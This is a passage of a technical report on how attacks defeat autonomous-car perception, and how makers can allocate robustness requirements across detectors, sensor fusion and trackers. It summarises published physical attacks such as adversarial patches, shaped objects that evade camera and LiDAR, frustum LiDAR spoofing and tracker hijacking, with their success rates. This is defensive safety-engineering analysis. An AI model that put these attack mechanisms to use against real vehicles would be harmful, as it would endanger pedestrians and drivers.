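*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that can prove it will detect certain objects whatever the attacker prints on a patch. It still appears to be the strongest certified patch defence for object detection. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues included only one other certified defence, ObjectSeeker's predecessor DetectorGuard. Newer certification work, such as *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), tests networks that give one label to a whole image.

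ObjectSeeker works with an ordinary detector and needs no retraining.

1. It draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line it blanks out everything on one side, then everything on the other, which gives 120 masked images.
2. It runs the detector on the original image and on all the masked ones. If there is a single patch of reasonable size, some of the lines miss it, and blanking the right side of such a line removes it entirely. With a patch on the pedestrian's chest, for example, one masked image may show only the legs and another only the head.
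3. It discards a box found in a masked image if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box with the same label from the original image, because the two are probably the same object. It merges the boxes that remain and adds them to the output. If the patch has hidden the pedestrian in the original image, the boxes around the legs or head survive.

The proof has to allow for an attacker who manipulates step 3, since the patch still influences the original image and many of the masked ones. Let $b$ be a box found in a masked image from which the patch is gone, and $g$ the true outline of the pedestrian. The attacker can't change $b$, but can try to get it discarded by creating a false box that covers more than 60% of it. The part of $b$ inside that false box has an area of at least $0.6\,|b|$, and at most $|b \setminus g|$ of this can lie off the pedestrian. The false box must therefore cover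 at least this share of the pedestrian:

$$\frac{0.6\,|b| - |b \setminus g|}{|g|}$$

The number is above zero whenever more than 40% of $b$ lies on the pedestrian. The attacker can then discard the good box only by supplying another box that also touches the pedestrian and has the right label. To certify a pedestrian in a given image, an engineer checks that a good box meeting this 40% condition exists for every position the patch could take.

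On KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car, Xiang and colleagues tested a square patch covering 1% of the image. They could certify 82.3% of objects if the patch was far from the object, 48.9% if it was close, and 10.3% if it could be anywhere, including on the object. DetectorGuard certified 0.7% in the last case. Accuracy without an attack fell only slightly, from 93.2% to 92.9% AP. The certification rates combine cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and since larger objects are generally easier to certify, the rate for pedestrians may be lower.

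The 10.3% also partly reflects how the test defines size. Suppose the example car's camera has a 60° field of view and a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. At 20.7 m, a square covering 1% of the image is 1.8 m wide and could hide the whole pedestrian from a human driver too. A patch 50 cm wide would cover only 0.08% of the image at that distance and 0.02% at 40 m. The certified rate for such a patch could be considerably higher, so a maker should state the limit in centimetres on the pedestrian and convert it to pixels at each distance.

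Computing time is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Even with 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, one image took 0.77 seconds on a single graphics processor, which would give the example car one complete result in the detection window. Eight processors and smaller images reduced this to 40 milliseconds, enough for about 35 results. In that setting, Xiang and colleagues could still certify 58.4% of objects in a set of everyday photographs, but only against patches far from the object. Using all 30 lines would take about three times as long.

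### From frames to a requirement

How often the car would find the pedestrian in time depends on the certified rate of 10.3% per image and on how failures are correlated between frames. If the 42 frames in the window were independent, the chance that none of them was certifiable would be $0.897^{42}$, about 1%, and a per-frame rate of 15% would be enough to reduce it to one in a thousand. But failures tend to persist from frame to frame. If either all 42 frames were certifiable or none were, the chance would be 90%, and the network would need a per-frame rate of 99.9% to reach one in a thousand.

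Correlation has the opposite effect if the tracker waits for five consecutive detections. With independent frames, a run of five certifiable ones would occur in only about one approach in 2,500. With identical frames it would occur in 10% of approaches. So no assumption about correlation is safe in general, and engineers have to evaluate whole approaches instead of converting an average. For the coat combined with a laser, the requirement might read:

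> With any single patch up to 50 cm square on the pedestrian's clothing, the network reports the pedestrian in five consecutive frames before the gap falls to 20.7 m, in at least 499 of every 500 approaches where the other safeguards fail.

An engineer can test this with the best patches available, or run the certification on every frame of each recorded approach and count the approaches with five certifiable frames in a row. The second method gives a lower bound, because the network may well detect the pedestrian in frames where detection can't be certified. Average precision (AP) can't replace either method, because it averages over many confidence thresholds, while the car uses one, and it doesn't show how misses cluster in time.

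### What one patch certificate leaves uncovered

ObjectSeeker's basic guarantee is that at least one box with the right label overlaps the pedestrian. The vehicle-level goal requires the pedestrian's position, but the box could cover half the street, and boxes in successive frames might differ too much for the tracker to link them. Xiang and colleagues can also prove that a box fits the object reasonably well, but only when the patch is far from the object.

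The method cannot defend against camouflage, because any mask that removes a pattern covering the whole target also removes the target. Two patches are much harder to defend against than one. In a trial on 200 everyday photographs, the certified rate for patches on the object was 5.1% with two patches of 0.5% each, compared with 18.0% for a single 1% patch on the full test set.

The proof allows any pixel values inside the patch, so glare or shadow matters only outside it. For example, a shadow across the pedestrian's legs may stop the detector from recognising the pedestrian once the mask has removed the rest of the body. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that formal methods can so far verify learned object detectors only for limited changes around a given image, so makers have to rely on tests for lighting in general. Chung, An and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye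 View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, improved a BEV detector's robustness to noise, weather and lighting changes by up to 33.8%, but those disturbances were natural and not chosen to fool the network.

The LiDAR network needs its own share and its own evidence, because a certificate for the camera network doesn't cover shifted or added laser points. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that detectors which group laser points into vertical columns withstood small shifts of the points well but were vulnerable to added points.

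It also does not cover appearing attacks. ObjectSeeker may make the poster problem worse, because a false pedestrian found in any one of the 120 masked images can reach the output.

### A small share or a large one

These results favour relying very little on the camera network against hiding attacks. The best certificate covers about a tenth of objects when the patch is on them, and empirical defences tend to lose much of their effect once attackers adapt to them. This evidence does not give a maker a sound basis for promising 499 in 500.

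The argument for a larger share is that a small one doesn't reduce the car's dependence on the network. Tracking, prediction and much of planning use the network's output and so inherit its errors. If fusion also requires the camera to confirm LiDAR detections, the maker may have credited four safeguards that all fail when the network does.

To find out which argument applies to a given car, engineers can delete the camera network's detections of the pedestrian for the whole window in simulation and count how often the car fails to brake. This failure rate estimates $r(a)$ for an attack that blinds only the camera network. They should repeat the test with wrong detections, such as a pedestrian reported 10 m too far away or labelled as a parked motorcycle, because fusion may handle missing detections better than confident wrong ones.

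If the car nearly always brakes, the small share is justified. If it seldom does, the formula returns a limit close to $L$, and no published camera defence comes close to supporting such a limit for a patch on the pedestrian. The maker would then do better to change the car than to specify that limit, for example by sending the LiDAR's unlabelled obstacles straight to the planner, as Autoware's design allows. This would help with the coat but not with the poster, because there the car needs a way to overrule a camera that wrongly reports a person.

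## How much to rely on sensor fusion

When the camera mistakes a person on a poster for a real pedestrian, only the car's LiDAR and radar can reveal the error. They must also detect a real pedestrian whose coat causes the camera to miss that person. Whether they can correct either error depends on how the car combines data from its sensors.

### Early fusion, late fusion and the braking rule

In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detection network, and software merges the resulting lists of objects. In *early fusion*, the car merges the data before any network detects objects. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) classifies feature-level fusion as early fusion. In feature-level fusion, separate networks extract patterns from the camera and LiDAR data, and a shared network turns the merged patterns into detections. Most recent research models use feature-level fusion.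 Apollo and Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware, use late fusion with hand-written rules, according to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Hand-written rules are easier to debug, and engineers can add safety rules to them directly.

Only late fusion produces a separate result for each sensor. An early-fusion network produces one result from all the sensors combined, so an assessor can't tell from it what the LiDAR alone would have detected.

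With separate votes, the car can brake if any sensor reports an object, if at least two of the three do, or only if all three do. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 10. Suppose also that the LiDAR wrongly reports an object at a given spot one time in 1,000, and the radar one time in 50. If these invented errors are independent, an attacker who fully controls what the camera detects achieves the following:

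| Braking rule | Attacker hides the pedestrian from the camera: car fails to brake | Attacker shows the camera a false pedestrian: car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports an object | 1 in 10,000 | Always |
| At least two report it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| All three report it | Always | 1 in 50,000 |

The two-of-three rule suits a car whose three sensors are all good at finding pedestrians, but few radars are. In principle, the rule tolerates an attack on any one sensor, whether the attack hides an object or fakes one. However, if an attacker stops the camera from detecting a pedestrian, the other two sensors must both detect the pedestrian, so the car misses everyone the radar misses. That is one pedestrian in ten, 100 times the limit of one in 1,000 used so far.

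Engineers who credit fusion with stopping attacks assume that an attacker can't defeat all the sensors at once. As Cao and colleagues explain, if one sensor is still right, some fusion algorithm could use it to get the right answer, but the car may not use that algorithm. A maker therefore has to show both that every attack in the attack set leaves at least one sensor working and that the car then acts on what that sensor measures. Experiments have produced counterexamples to both claims.

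### Objects that several sensors miss

Cao and colleagues tried to refute the first claim with a single object, since changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the point cloud. With full knowledge of the networks, they reshaped a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, and tested them on four pairings of camera and LiDAR networks from the two open driving systems. They digitally inserted each type of object into 100 recorded street scenes, 7 m ahead of the car, where the system had always detected the ordinary version.

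An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object. Attacks succeeded in every scene with the cone and the bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with the toy car. When both networks miss an object, no rule for combining their outputs can help, not even braking whenever either one detects something. Random dents of about the same size in the cone worked in only 8% of scenes, so success depended on the design of the shape and not just on damage.

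The adversarial cone evaded detection in more than 95% of trials at distances from 5 to 35 m, which covers most of the detection window. Much of that range is far enough away to matter for braking, since a car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop within 7 m. In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h missed the adversarial cone in every frame and hit it in all 100 runs, but always stopped for an ordinary cone.

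The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, a LiDAR network detected a specially shaped 75 cm cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain cube. This test had no camera. Cao and colleagues tested both sensors together only in miniature, with a phone camera and a cone at less than a sixth of full size. Both networks missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, all equivalent to about 3 m from a full-sized car. The experiments refute the general assumption, but they hid objects rather than people, so they give no failure rate for a pedestrian who carries such an object or stands behind it.

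None of these tests included a radar. Cao and colleagues expect that adding one would make the attack harder, though they note that an object's shape also affects its radar reflections. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes a single object meant to defeat all three sensors, with a smooth metal surface that deflects radar, a coloured patch for the camera and reflective properties that interfere with the LiDAR. Khan and colleagues cite work of this kind as able to get past redundancy checks. A brief description in a survey is no basis for estimating a failure rate, but it is reason enough to test the radar against metal shapes before relying on it to work when the camera and LiDAR fail.

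Attacks that make false objects appear can also target more than one sensor at once. In a simulation, Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR points, causing the system to report false objects with high confidence. Such an attack can satisfy a two-out-of-three rule because it fools two sensors.

### Learned fusion with one sensor attacked

The second claim, that the car will use whichever sensor still works, is hardest to support for learned fusion. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed the shape and colour of an object to sit on a car's roof and hide the car from a detector that merges camera and LiDAR features. The same object had to work on every car in a dataset. They inserted it digitally into the public KITTI dataset and their own larger one, XENITH,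 and also attacked a LiDAR-only detector.

| Detector | Part of the detector the object targets | Cars hidden, KITTI | Cars hidden, XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 32% | 24% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Neither (random shape and colours) | 6% | 5% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 8% | 10% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 26% | 43% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 33% | 43% |

Adding the camera protected against objects designed for the LiDAR. But an attacker can target the camera instead, and on XENITH that made cars easier to hide than they had been from the LiDAR alone. The percentages probably overstate the danger somewhat, because Tu and colleagues counted a car as hidden unless the area shared by a detected box and the car's true box was more than 70% of the area the two covered together. The planner would often brake for a box that fits less well.

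In 12% of cases on XENITH, the object also made the detector report distant vehicles that did not exist. Adversarial training, combined with a filter for noisy image features, reduced hiding from 43% to 4% but reduced these false detections only from 12% to 8%. Tu and colleagues trace the remaining false detections partly to the fusion step, which can attach an object's image features to laser points far behind it.

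Cheng and colleagues left the LiDAR data untouched and attacked six fusion models and one camera-only model using only printed patches, which are much cheaper than lasers or 3D-printed shapes. A patch on the target object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the usual threshold of 0.5. For two of the models, a patch on the background, such as the road surface, hid nearby objects, including pedestrians in one example, and mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353. A conventional road patch had no effect on another fusion model, so the weakness depends on the design, and each maker has to test its own model.

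Tampering with LiDAR data alone can also make a fusion network miss cars. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) simulated false laser points above the roofs of 100 cars and left the camera images unchanged. The fusion network, MVX-Net, stopped detecting 39% of the cars with 20 added points and 99% with 200. The attack used knowledge of the network's internals.

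The most recent measurements are for cameras fused with radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five fusion algorithms, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth, by disturbing one sensor at a time. The eight kinds of camera disturbance were blurs, including the kind that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's stabiliser, and distortion from an extra lens. Even moderate camera disturbances severely reduced performance on both tasks. The three kinds of radar disturbance did much less harm, especially to object detection.

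Zhou and colleagues say the difference arises because the algorithms depend heavily on camera features and filter the radar data. The apparent robustness to radar attacks is therefore not very reassuring, because a network that hardly used its radar would show the same result. The attackers also did not tune the blurs to the networks, so a patch or lens designed for a particular network could do more damage.

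An early-fusion network therefore counts as one safeguard in the allocation, however many sensors feed it. Its share of the robustness has to be based on tests of the whole network, attacking each sensor in turn and then all of them together.

### False points in line with a real object

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports both the strongest experimental support for fusion and one of the most effective attacks on it. The study assumed an attacker who can add up to 200 false points to the LiDAR scan but can't touch the camera and doesn't know the networks. It first tested *naive spoofing*, which places the points without regard to what the camera sees. Three of the four fusion algorithms in this test usually accepted the false object less than 5% of the time, and some less than 1%. The exception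 was EPNET, but nearly 40% of its detections were wrong even without an attack.

The attackers then exploited the camera's inability to measure distance. A box drawn around a car in the image fixes only the car's direction, so the car could be anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region extending from the camera. This region, with its tip cut off, is called a frustum, and LiDAR points anywhere inside it are consistent with the image. In a *frustum attack*, the attacker adds LiDAR points in front of or behind a real object, and the camera's correct detection appears to confirm them.

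Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven algorithms, three that used only LiDAR and four that fused it with a camera. They called a target attackable if at least one combination of distance and number of points worked. Nearly every target between 15 and 40 m away was attackable with a false object, which generally needed fewer than 20 points on average. At 35 m, attackers could also make about half of the real vehicles disappear from every algorithm except EPNET. These figures assume that the attacker finds the best combination for each scene, and a single attempt at a fixed distance would succeed less often.

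In a staged simulation, an eighth system, Apollo, braked hard and stopped in its lane for false points in front of a real car. The researchers altered recorded sensor data, ran Apollo on it and replayed the resulting commands.

Suppose an attacker uses this method on the pedestrian in the example, 22 m away, and places false points 10 m farther back. The camera correctly reports a person in that direction. If the fusion takes the distance from the false points, the planner is told that the pedestrian is 32 m away and starts braking 10 m too late. By the earlier formula, the car hits the pedestrian at about 43 km/h. The vote that somebody is there was correct, but the goal also requires the correct position. Hallyburton and colleagues used cars as targets, and a pedestrian 50 cm wide fills only 1.3° at 22 m, so the attacker would have to aim more precisely.

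Points placed in front of a real object also weaken the two-out-of-three rule. If the car matches detections by direction alone, an attacker who controls one sensor gets a second vote from the camera, which detects the real object in the same direction. Requiring detections to match in distance prevents this only if a second sensor measures distance well. Radar does, but Hallyburton and colleagues tested without it. A planner could also brake for the nearest distance that any sensor reports. Points behind the pedestrian would then not help the attacker as long as another sensor got the distance right, but points in front would cause false braking.

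### Guarantees for fused detectors

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a different kind of evidence for fusion. They prove lower limits on how well a detector finds the car ahead when an adversary may turn that car by any angle, or put it at any distance, within a stated range. Their method runs the detector many times with random noise added to the image and the laser points, then takes the median answer. The noise blurs the difference between neighbouring angles, so results at closely spaced test angles also limit how badly the detector can do at the angles between them. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence because the method relies on sampling.

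The table compares two fusion models with a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector in 62 simulated scenes for each kind of movement. It shows the share of scenes with a guarantee over the widest ranges tested. "Detected" means that the model's confidence is above 0.8, and "located" means that the predicted box and the true outline overlap by at least half of the volume they cover together.

| Detector | Sensors | Turned up to 30°: detected | Turned up to 30°: located | 10 to 15 m away: detected | 10 to 15 m away: located |
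|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs is the only detector with any guarantee on location in these ranges, which is a real gain from fusion. It combines candidates from an image detector with those from SECOND, the LiDAR detector in the second row. The other fusion model has the best result in the table for detecting a turned car, but no guarantee when the distance varies. It merges the sensors differently, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it depends too much on image features. SECOND's zeros are partly due to the high confidence threshold, because in tests it often located the car well but with confidence below 0.8.

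These guarantees cover an ordinary car in an unusual position, but not patches, shaped objects or false laser points. They come from a simulator with images of only 64 by 87 pixels. A maker could use the method to support its claim for ordinary driving, where a turning car is common, but not to show that the system withstands the coat.

### Limits on LiDAR spoofing

Another argument for fusion is that spoofing equipment has limits. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, each laser beam can record at most one point, the points must lie at the sensor's fixed vertical angles, and the attacker can cover only about 10° horizontally. But at a distance of 22 m, 10° spans almost 4 m, which is more than enough for a pedestrian.

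Movement is a harder obstacle. Hallyburton and colleagues used physical equipment to place false points at chosen distances behind a real car, but the spoofer and the victim's LiDAR were both stationary. To attack a moving car, the spoofer has to keep its laser on a small sensor while the distance and angle change, which nobody had fully demonstrated at the time of their paper. The example car covers 19 m during the detection window. A spoofer straight ahead would need to adjust its aim less than one at the roadside, since the angle hardly changes as the car approaches.

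A maker shouldn't treat such limits as permanent. Early equipment could reliably place 60 false points in a scan, and a study published a year later reached 200. The protection from newer LiDARs' varying pulse timing also depends on the sensor model and the attacker's current equipment. The maker should measure what a spoofer can do to the LiDAR it installs, with the car driving at 50 km/h, and repeat the test when better spoofers appear. Until it has run the first test, a demonstration on a stationary sensor is a reason to include spoofing in the attack set, even without a demonstration at speed.

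### When fusion earns credit

Fusion can count against an attack if the attack leaves enough sensors working for the car's braking rule and those sensors can supply everything the planner needs, including distance. For a late-fusion car, this gives different conditions for each attack:

| Attack | Braking rule under which fusion may count | What the maker must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned coat | Any sensor; two of three if the LiDAR and radar both find pedestrians reliably | LiDAR and radar detections reach the planner without confirmation from the camera, and the coat doesn't impair either sensor |
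| Laser that hides or displaces the pedestrian in the LiDAR data | Any sensor, with braking for the nearest reported distance | Another sensor measures the pedestrian's distance accurately enough to brake in time |
| False LiDAR points in empty space | Two of three, or all three | The camera and radar seldom report an object in the same place |
| False LiDAR points in line with a real object | Two of three, or all three | A match requires the same distance as well as the same direction |
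| Life-sized poster | Two of three, or all three, voting on whether the object is a person | The LiDAR and radar don't mistake the poster for a person |
| One object designed against the camera and LiDAR | Any sensor, with credit for the radar alone | The radar detects the pedestrian in time despite the object |

A poster on a board is solid, so the LiDAR will correctly detect an object there. If the sensors vote only on whether an object is present, the LiDAR's detection will support the camera's mistake about what the object is.

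A maker also can't claim the credit in every row for the same car. It gets no credit against the poster if the car brakes on any single sensor's report, and none against the coat if all three sensors must agree. The two-out-of-three rule can earn it credit against both, but only if the radar is much better at detecting pedestrians than the one assumed here.

The credit given to sensor fusion should be based on the remaining sensors' failure rate, measured during the attack. Without evidence that those sensors fail independently, the maker can claim no better performance than the best of them achieves alone, and under the two-out-of-three rule it has to add their miss rates together.

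## How much to rely on tracking and memory

During the detection window, the camera network gets about 42 chances to find the pedestrian. The tracker combines the results, keeping objects that the detector briefly loses and ignoring those that appear only briefly. An attack that works in most but not all frames may therefore not change what the planner receives. The amount of protection depends on two settings and on whether the attack succeeds in many consecutive frames.

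### Creating and deleting tracks

Most driving systems use *tracking by detection*, in which a detector finds the objects in each frame and a separate tracker links them over time. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *Adversarial Tracking*.

1. Each track stores the position and size of an object's box in the image, and how fast they are changing. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, predicts where the box will be in the next frame.
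2. A matching algorithm pairs the predicted boxes with the newly detected ones, often by how much they overlap.
3. The filter moves each matched track part of the way from its prediction towards the detection. The noisier the engineers assume the detector to be, the closer the track stays to its own prediction.

The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after $R$ frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a published recommendation of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, which at 30 frames a second gives $H = 6$ and $R = 60$. According to the paper, deployed systems usually have smaller values.

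Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The chances that it succeeds for 60 frames in a row, to delete a track, and for 6 in a row, to create a false one, are

$$0.9^{60} \approx 0.002 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^{6} \approx 0.53$$

So the attacker deletes a real object's track about 0.2% of the time and creates a false one about 53% of the time. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack aimed only at the detector must succeed on over 98% of frames to erase an object, and no published attack had come close to that rate. Even an attack that succeeded on 98.3% of frames (59 in 60) would delete the track only 36% of the time if each frame's success were independent.

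With these settings, a track survives for 2 seconds without a detection, longer than the 1.4 seconds the example car takes to get from 40 m to 20.7 m. If the pedestrian already has a track when the attack begins, an attack that only suppresses detections can't delete it in that time, even if it succeeds in every frame.

But the pedestrian in the example comes into clear view only at 40 m, and may be wearing the patterned coat from the start. The tracker then has no existing track to maintain, so the attacker only has to prevent six detections in a row. If the coat has an independent 50% chance of hiding the pedestrian in each of the 42 frames, 73% of encounters contain no run of six detections, so the tracker makes a mediocre attack more effective. If the coat works in 90% of frames, a track forms in only about one encounter in 30,000.

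### One patch in many frames

The 0.2% figure for deleting a track is also too low for a printed patch, because the same network processes the same pattern throughout, so success in one frame tends to continue into the next. The table holds the average success rate at 90% and varies only how strongly successes persist.

| How successes follow one another | Attack lasts 60 frames (deletes a track) | Attack lasts 6 frames (creates a false track) |
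|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2% | 53% |
| 99% of successes are followed by another | 50% | 86% |
| The attack works in every frame or in none | 90% | 90% |

Persistence raises the chance of deleting a track by a factor of several hundred, but less than doubles the chance of creating one. Multiplying per-frame rates therefore greatly overstates the tracker's protection against hiding attacks. Before a track forms, correlation between frames helps the car. A coat that works throughout half of all encounters and never in the rest prevents a new track in 50% of them, compared with 73% if frames were independent.

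Wu and colleagues computed a single pattern of small pixel changes on images from one simulated town, then added it to every frame of video from seven towns. It lowered tracking accuracy with both of the detectors they attacked. Patterns computed separately for each frame did more damage. With the weaker detector, these patterns reduced HOTA, a score out of 100 for finding objects and identifying them consistently across frames, from 53–56 to 15–17.

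They conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise tracking, which seems to contradict Jia and colleagues. But their attacks mostly flooded the image with false boxes, while Jia and colleagues counted the frames needed to erase an object. A tracker that creates tracks after a few frames and deletes them after many is more vulnerable to false boxes than to missing ones. The experiment also overstates the danger, because the false boxes produced by the unchanging pattern were mostly labelled as birds or chairs, which a driving system would often filter out. An attacker also can't print changes to every pixel of a camera's image.

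### Memory for traffic signs

The strongest results in favour of memory come from commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports tests of four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 on the roof of a parking structure. The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks, computed patches for each on two research networks, and stuck them on stop signs and speed limit signs. Of the 30 combinations of attack, network, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs and the other two succeeded in all three. The original papers had reported that their attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks about half the time.

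To test the cars' memory, the researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still kept the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing its location. This memory is tied to the sign's location and lasts far longer than an object track.

With such a memory, a hiding attack must succeed at *all* moments when the car could register the sign, whereas an appearing attack needs to succeed at *any* one of them. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If a hiding attack succeeds in stretch $i$ with probability $h_i$ and an appearing attack with probability $s_i$, and the stretches are independent, then

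$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} h_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - s_i)$$

With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%. The researchers applied these formulas to two attacks by Zhao and colleagues, using success rates measured outdoors on research networks. Frame by frame, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack was more successful. When the attacker knew the network, the estimated success rate was 45% for the hiding attack and 88% for the appearing attack. These rates fell to 12% and 64% when the attacks had to transfer to other networks.

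The estimates for hiding depend heavily on how quickly the car memorises a sign. The researchers didn't know this time, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. With their formula and the rates measured at 50 km/h, the 45% becomes about 0.1% if memorising takes 0.05 seconds and 71% if it takes 1 second.

It is also unclear how far memory explains the 28 failures. The one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack too, and both successful attacks were on a car that remembered them. The attackers had no access to the cars' networks, so the patches may have transferred badly. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, so they took over 13 seconds to cover the last 30 m. At 50 km/h, a car covers this distance in about 2 seconds and has far fewer chances to register the sign.

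Braking depends on when the car registers an object, as well as whether it does. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack succeeded against the network it was designed for in at least 99% of frames at every distance from 15 m to 30 m. It was weakest between 5 m and 10 m, where it succeeded in 57% of frames. If the car first registers a pedestrian at 8 m, it will hit them even if it tracks them without interruption from then on.

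A memory for places also suits signs because signs don't move. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s can be 84 m away after a minute, so a car that remembered people this way would brake for empty road. Even over the 2 seconds that a tracker allows, if the detector loses a pedestrian crossing at that speed and the pedestrian stops, the tracked position can move up to 2.8 m past them, possibly out of the car's path.

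### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues found an attack on the tracker that doesn't require 60 successful frames. In *tracker hijacking*, the attacker moves an object's detected box instead of only erasing it. The new box is close enough to the old one that the tracker matches it to the existing track, so the Kalman filter treats the shift as real movement and gives the track a false velocity. When the attack stops, the real object reappears in the detections, but the track has moved too far away to match it. The track continues along its false path for up to $R$ frames, and the real object has no track until the detector has found it $H$ times.

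The attack exploits the mechanism that corrects the tracker's errors. A filter has to adjust its velocity estimate when detections disagree with its prediction, or it would lose track of cars that change lanes. Giving detections less weight would make hijacking harder, but would also slow the filter's response when a pedestrian really changes direction.

The test used 20 clips of real driving, chosen to suit the attack, with a small area on the back of a vehicle digitally altered. Hijacking took two to three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most about 25% for an attack that only erased the vehicle from the detections. A single frame was enough in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. Results were similar for different values of $H$ and $R$, so a maker can't solve the problem by adjusting those thresholds.

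In a *move-in* hijacking attack, a car parked at the roadside appears to pull out, and the false track can last 2 seconds. In a *move-out* attack, an obstacle ahead appears to leave the lane. With the recommended settings, the obstacle stays missing for 0.2 seconds after the attack ends, during which the example car travels 2.8 m. If this gap delays braking past the last safe moment, the car hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h. The gap may last much longer with a printed pattern, because the pattern stays in view and the attacker only has to keep suppressing the real detection once the track has started to drift.

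The near-perfect success rate applies when the attacker has already moved the box as intended in three consecutive frames, which is the harder part. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the whole attack, including computing the patch, and the attack succeeded in only 8.3% of cases against one detector and 24.8% against three others. The real box often vanished without a replacement, or several boxes appeared.

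Their own attack controls the box much better. It succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests across four detectors, four trackers and two sets of driving clips, and the successful attacks took 2.8 frames on average. The attack needs full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker, because trackers work in very similar ways.

Ma and colleagues then printed patches 74 cm square, stuck them on the back of a real car and filmed it with a camera set up like Apollo's. The hijack succeeded against Apollo's detector and tracker in 31 of 40 clips (77.5%), with rates of 85% in bright daylight and 70% inside a parking structure. To see how Apollo would react, they fed the displaced tracks into a driving simulator at 20 and 40 km/h. The simulated car made a needless emergency stop in 91% of the move-in runs and crashed in 71% of the move-out runs. These runs simulate what happens after a hijack has succeeded,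 so the rates aren't the chance that a car on the road will crash when it meets the patch.

Both research groups attacked tracks of vehicles, and a pedestrian's box is smaller. If a match requires the shared area of two boxes to be at least 30% of the total area they cover, an attacker can move the box of a car 1.8 m wide sideways by almost a metre in one frame, but the box of a person 50 cm wide by only 27 cm. That may still be enough to mislead the tracker, because 27 cm in a thirtieth of a second is a speed of 8 m/s. If the filter's velocity estimate changed by only a tenth of that, the track would drift by more than a metre during the detection window. Nobody has published a comparable test on a pedestrian in a patterned coat, so a maker would have to run one before claiming the smaller box gives any protection.

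### Camouflage whose effect changes with the viewing angle

A tracker can also go wrong when an object's detected position never jumps. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed pattern for the body of a vehicle that makes the detector's error grow as the viewing angle changes. To a passing car, the camouflaged vehicle seems to slide towards its lane. Over the three frames of the attack, the detected position was off by an average of 0.12 m, 0.29 m and 0.52 m. Each error is small enough to look like ordinary noise, but together they look like the start of a lane change. The sequence is consistent from frame to frame, so a tracker that checks for consistency will accept it.

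Ju and colleagues drew the pattern digitally onto vehicles in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They ran the altered images through three camera detectors and two versions of the downstream software, each with a tracker, a prediction module and a planner. In scenes they hadn't used to design the pattern, the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55% of cases with one version and 62% with the other. Braking that hard exceeds the 0.25 g limit in the example car's false-braking goal. The highest rate they report, 87.5%, is seven of eight scenes that they used both to design and to test the pattern, so it is weak evidence about other scenes.

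Several things limit the threat. The researchers chose scenes in which the viewing angle changed enough for the attack to work, and they never painted a real vehicle. The patterns also transferred poorly to detectors they weren't designed for, shifting the final position by at most 0.13 m, so an attacker would need to know which detector the car uses or have a close copy of it. But once the pattern is on a parked vehicle, the attack needs no equipment and would affect every passing car with the same network.

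### Trackers with learned memory

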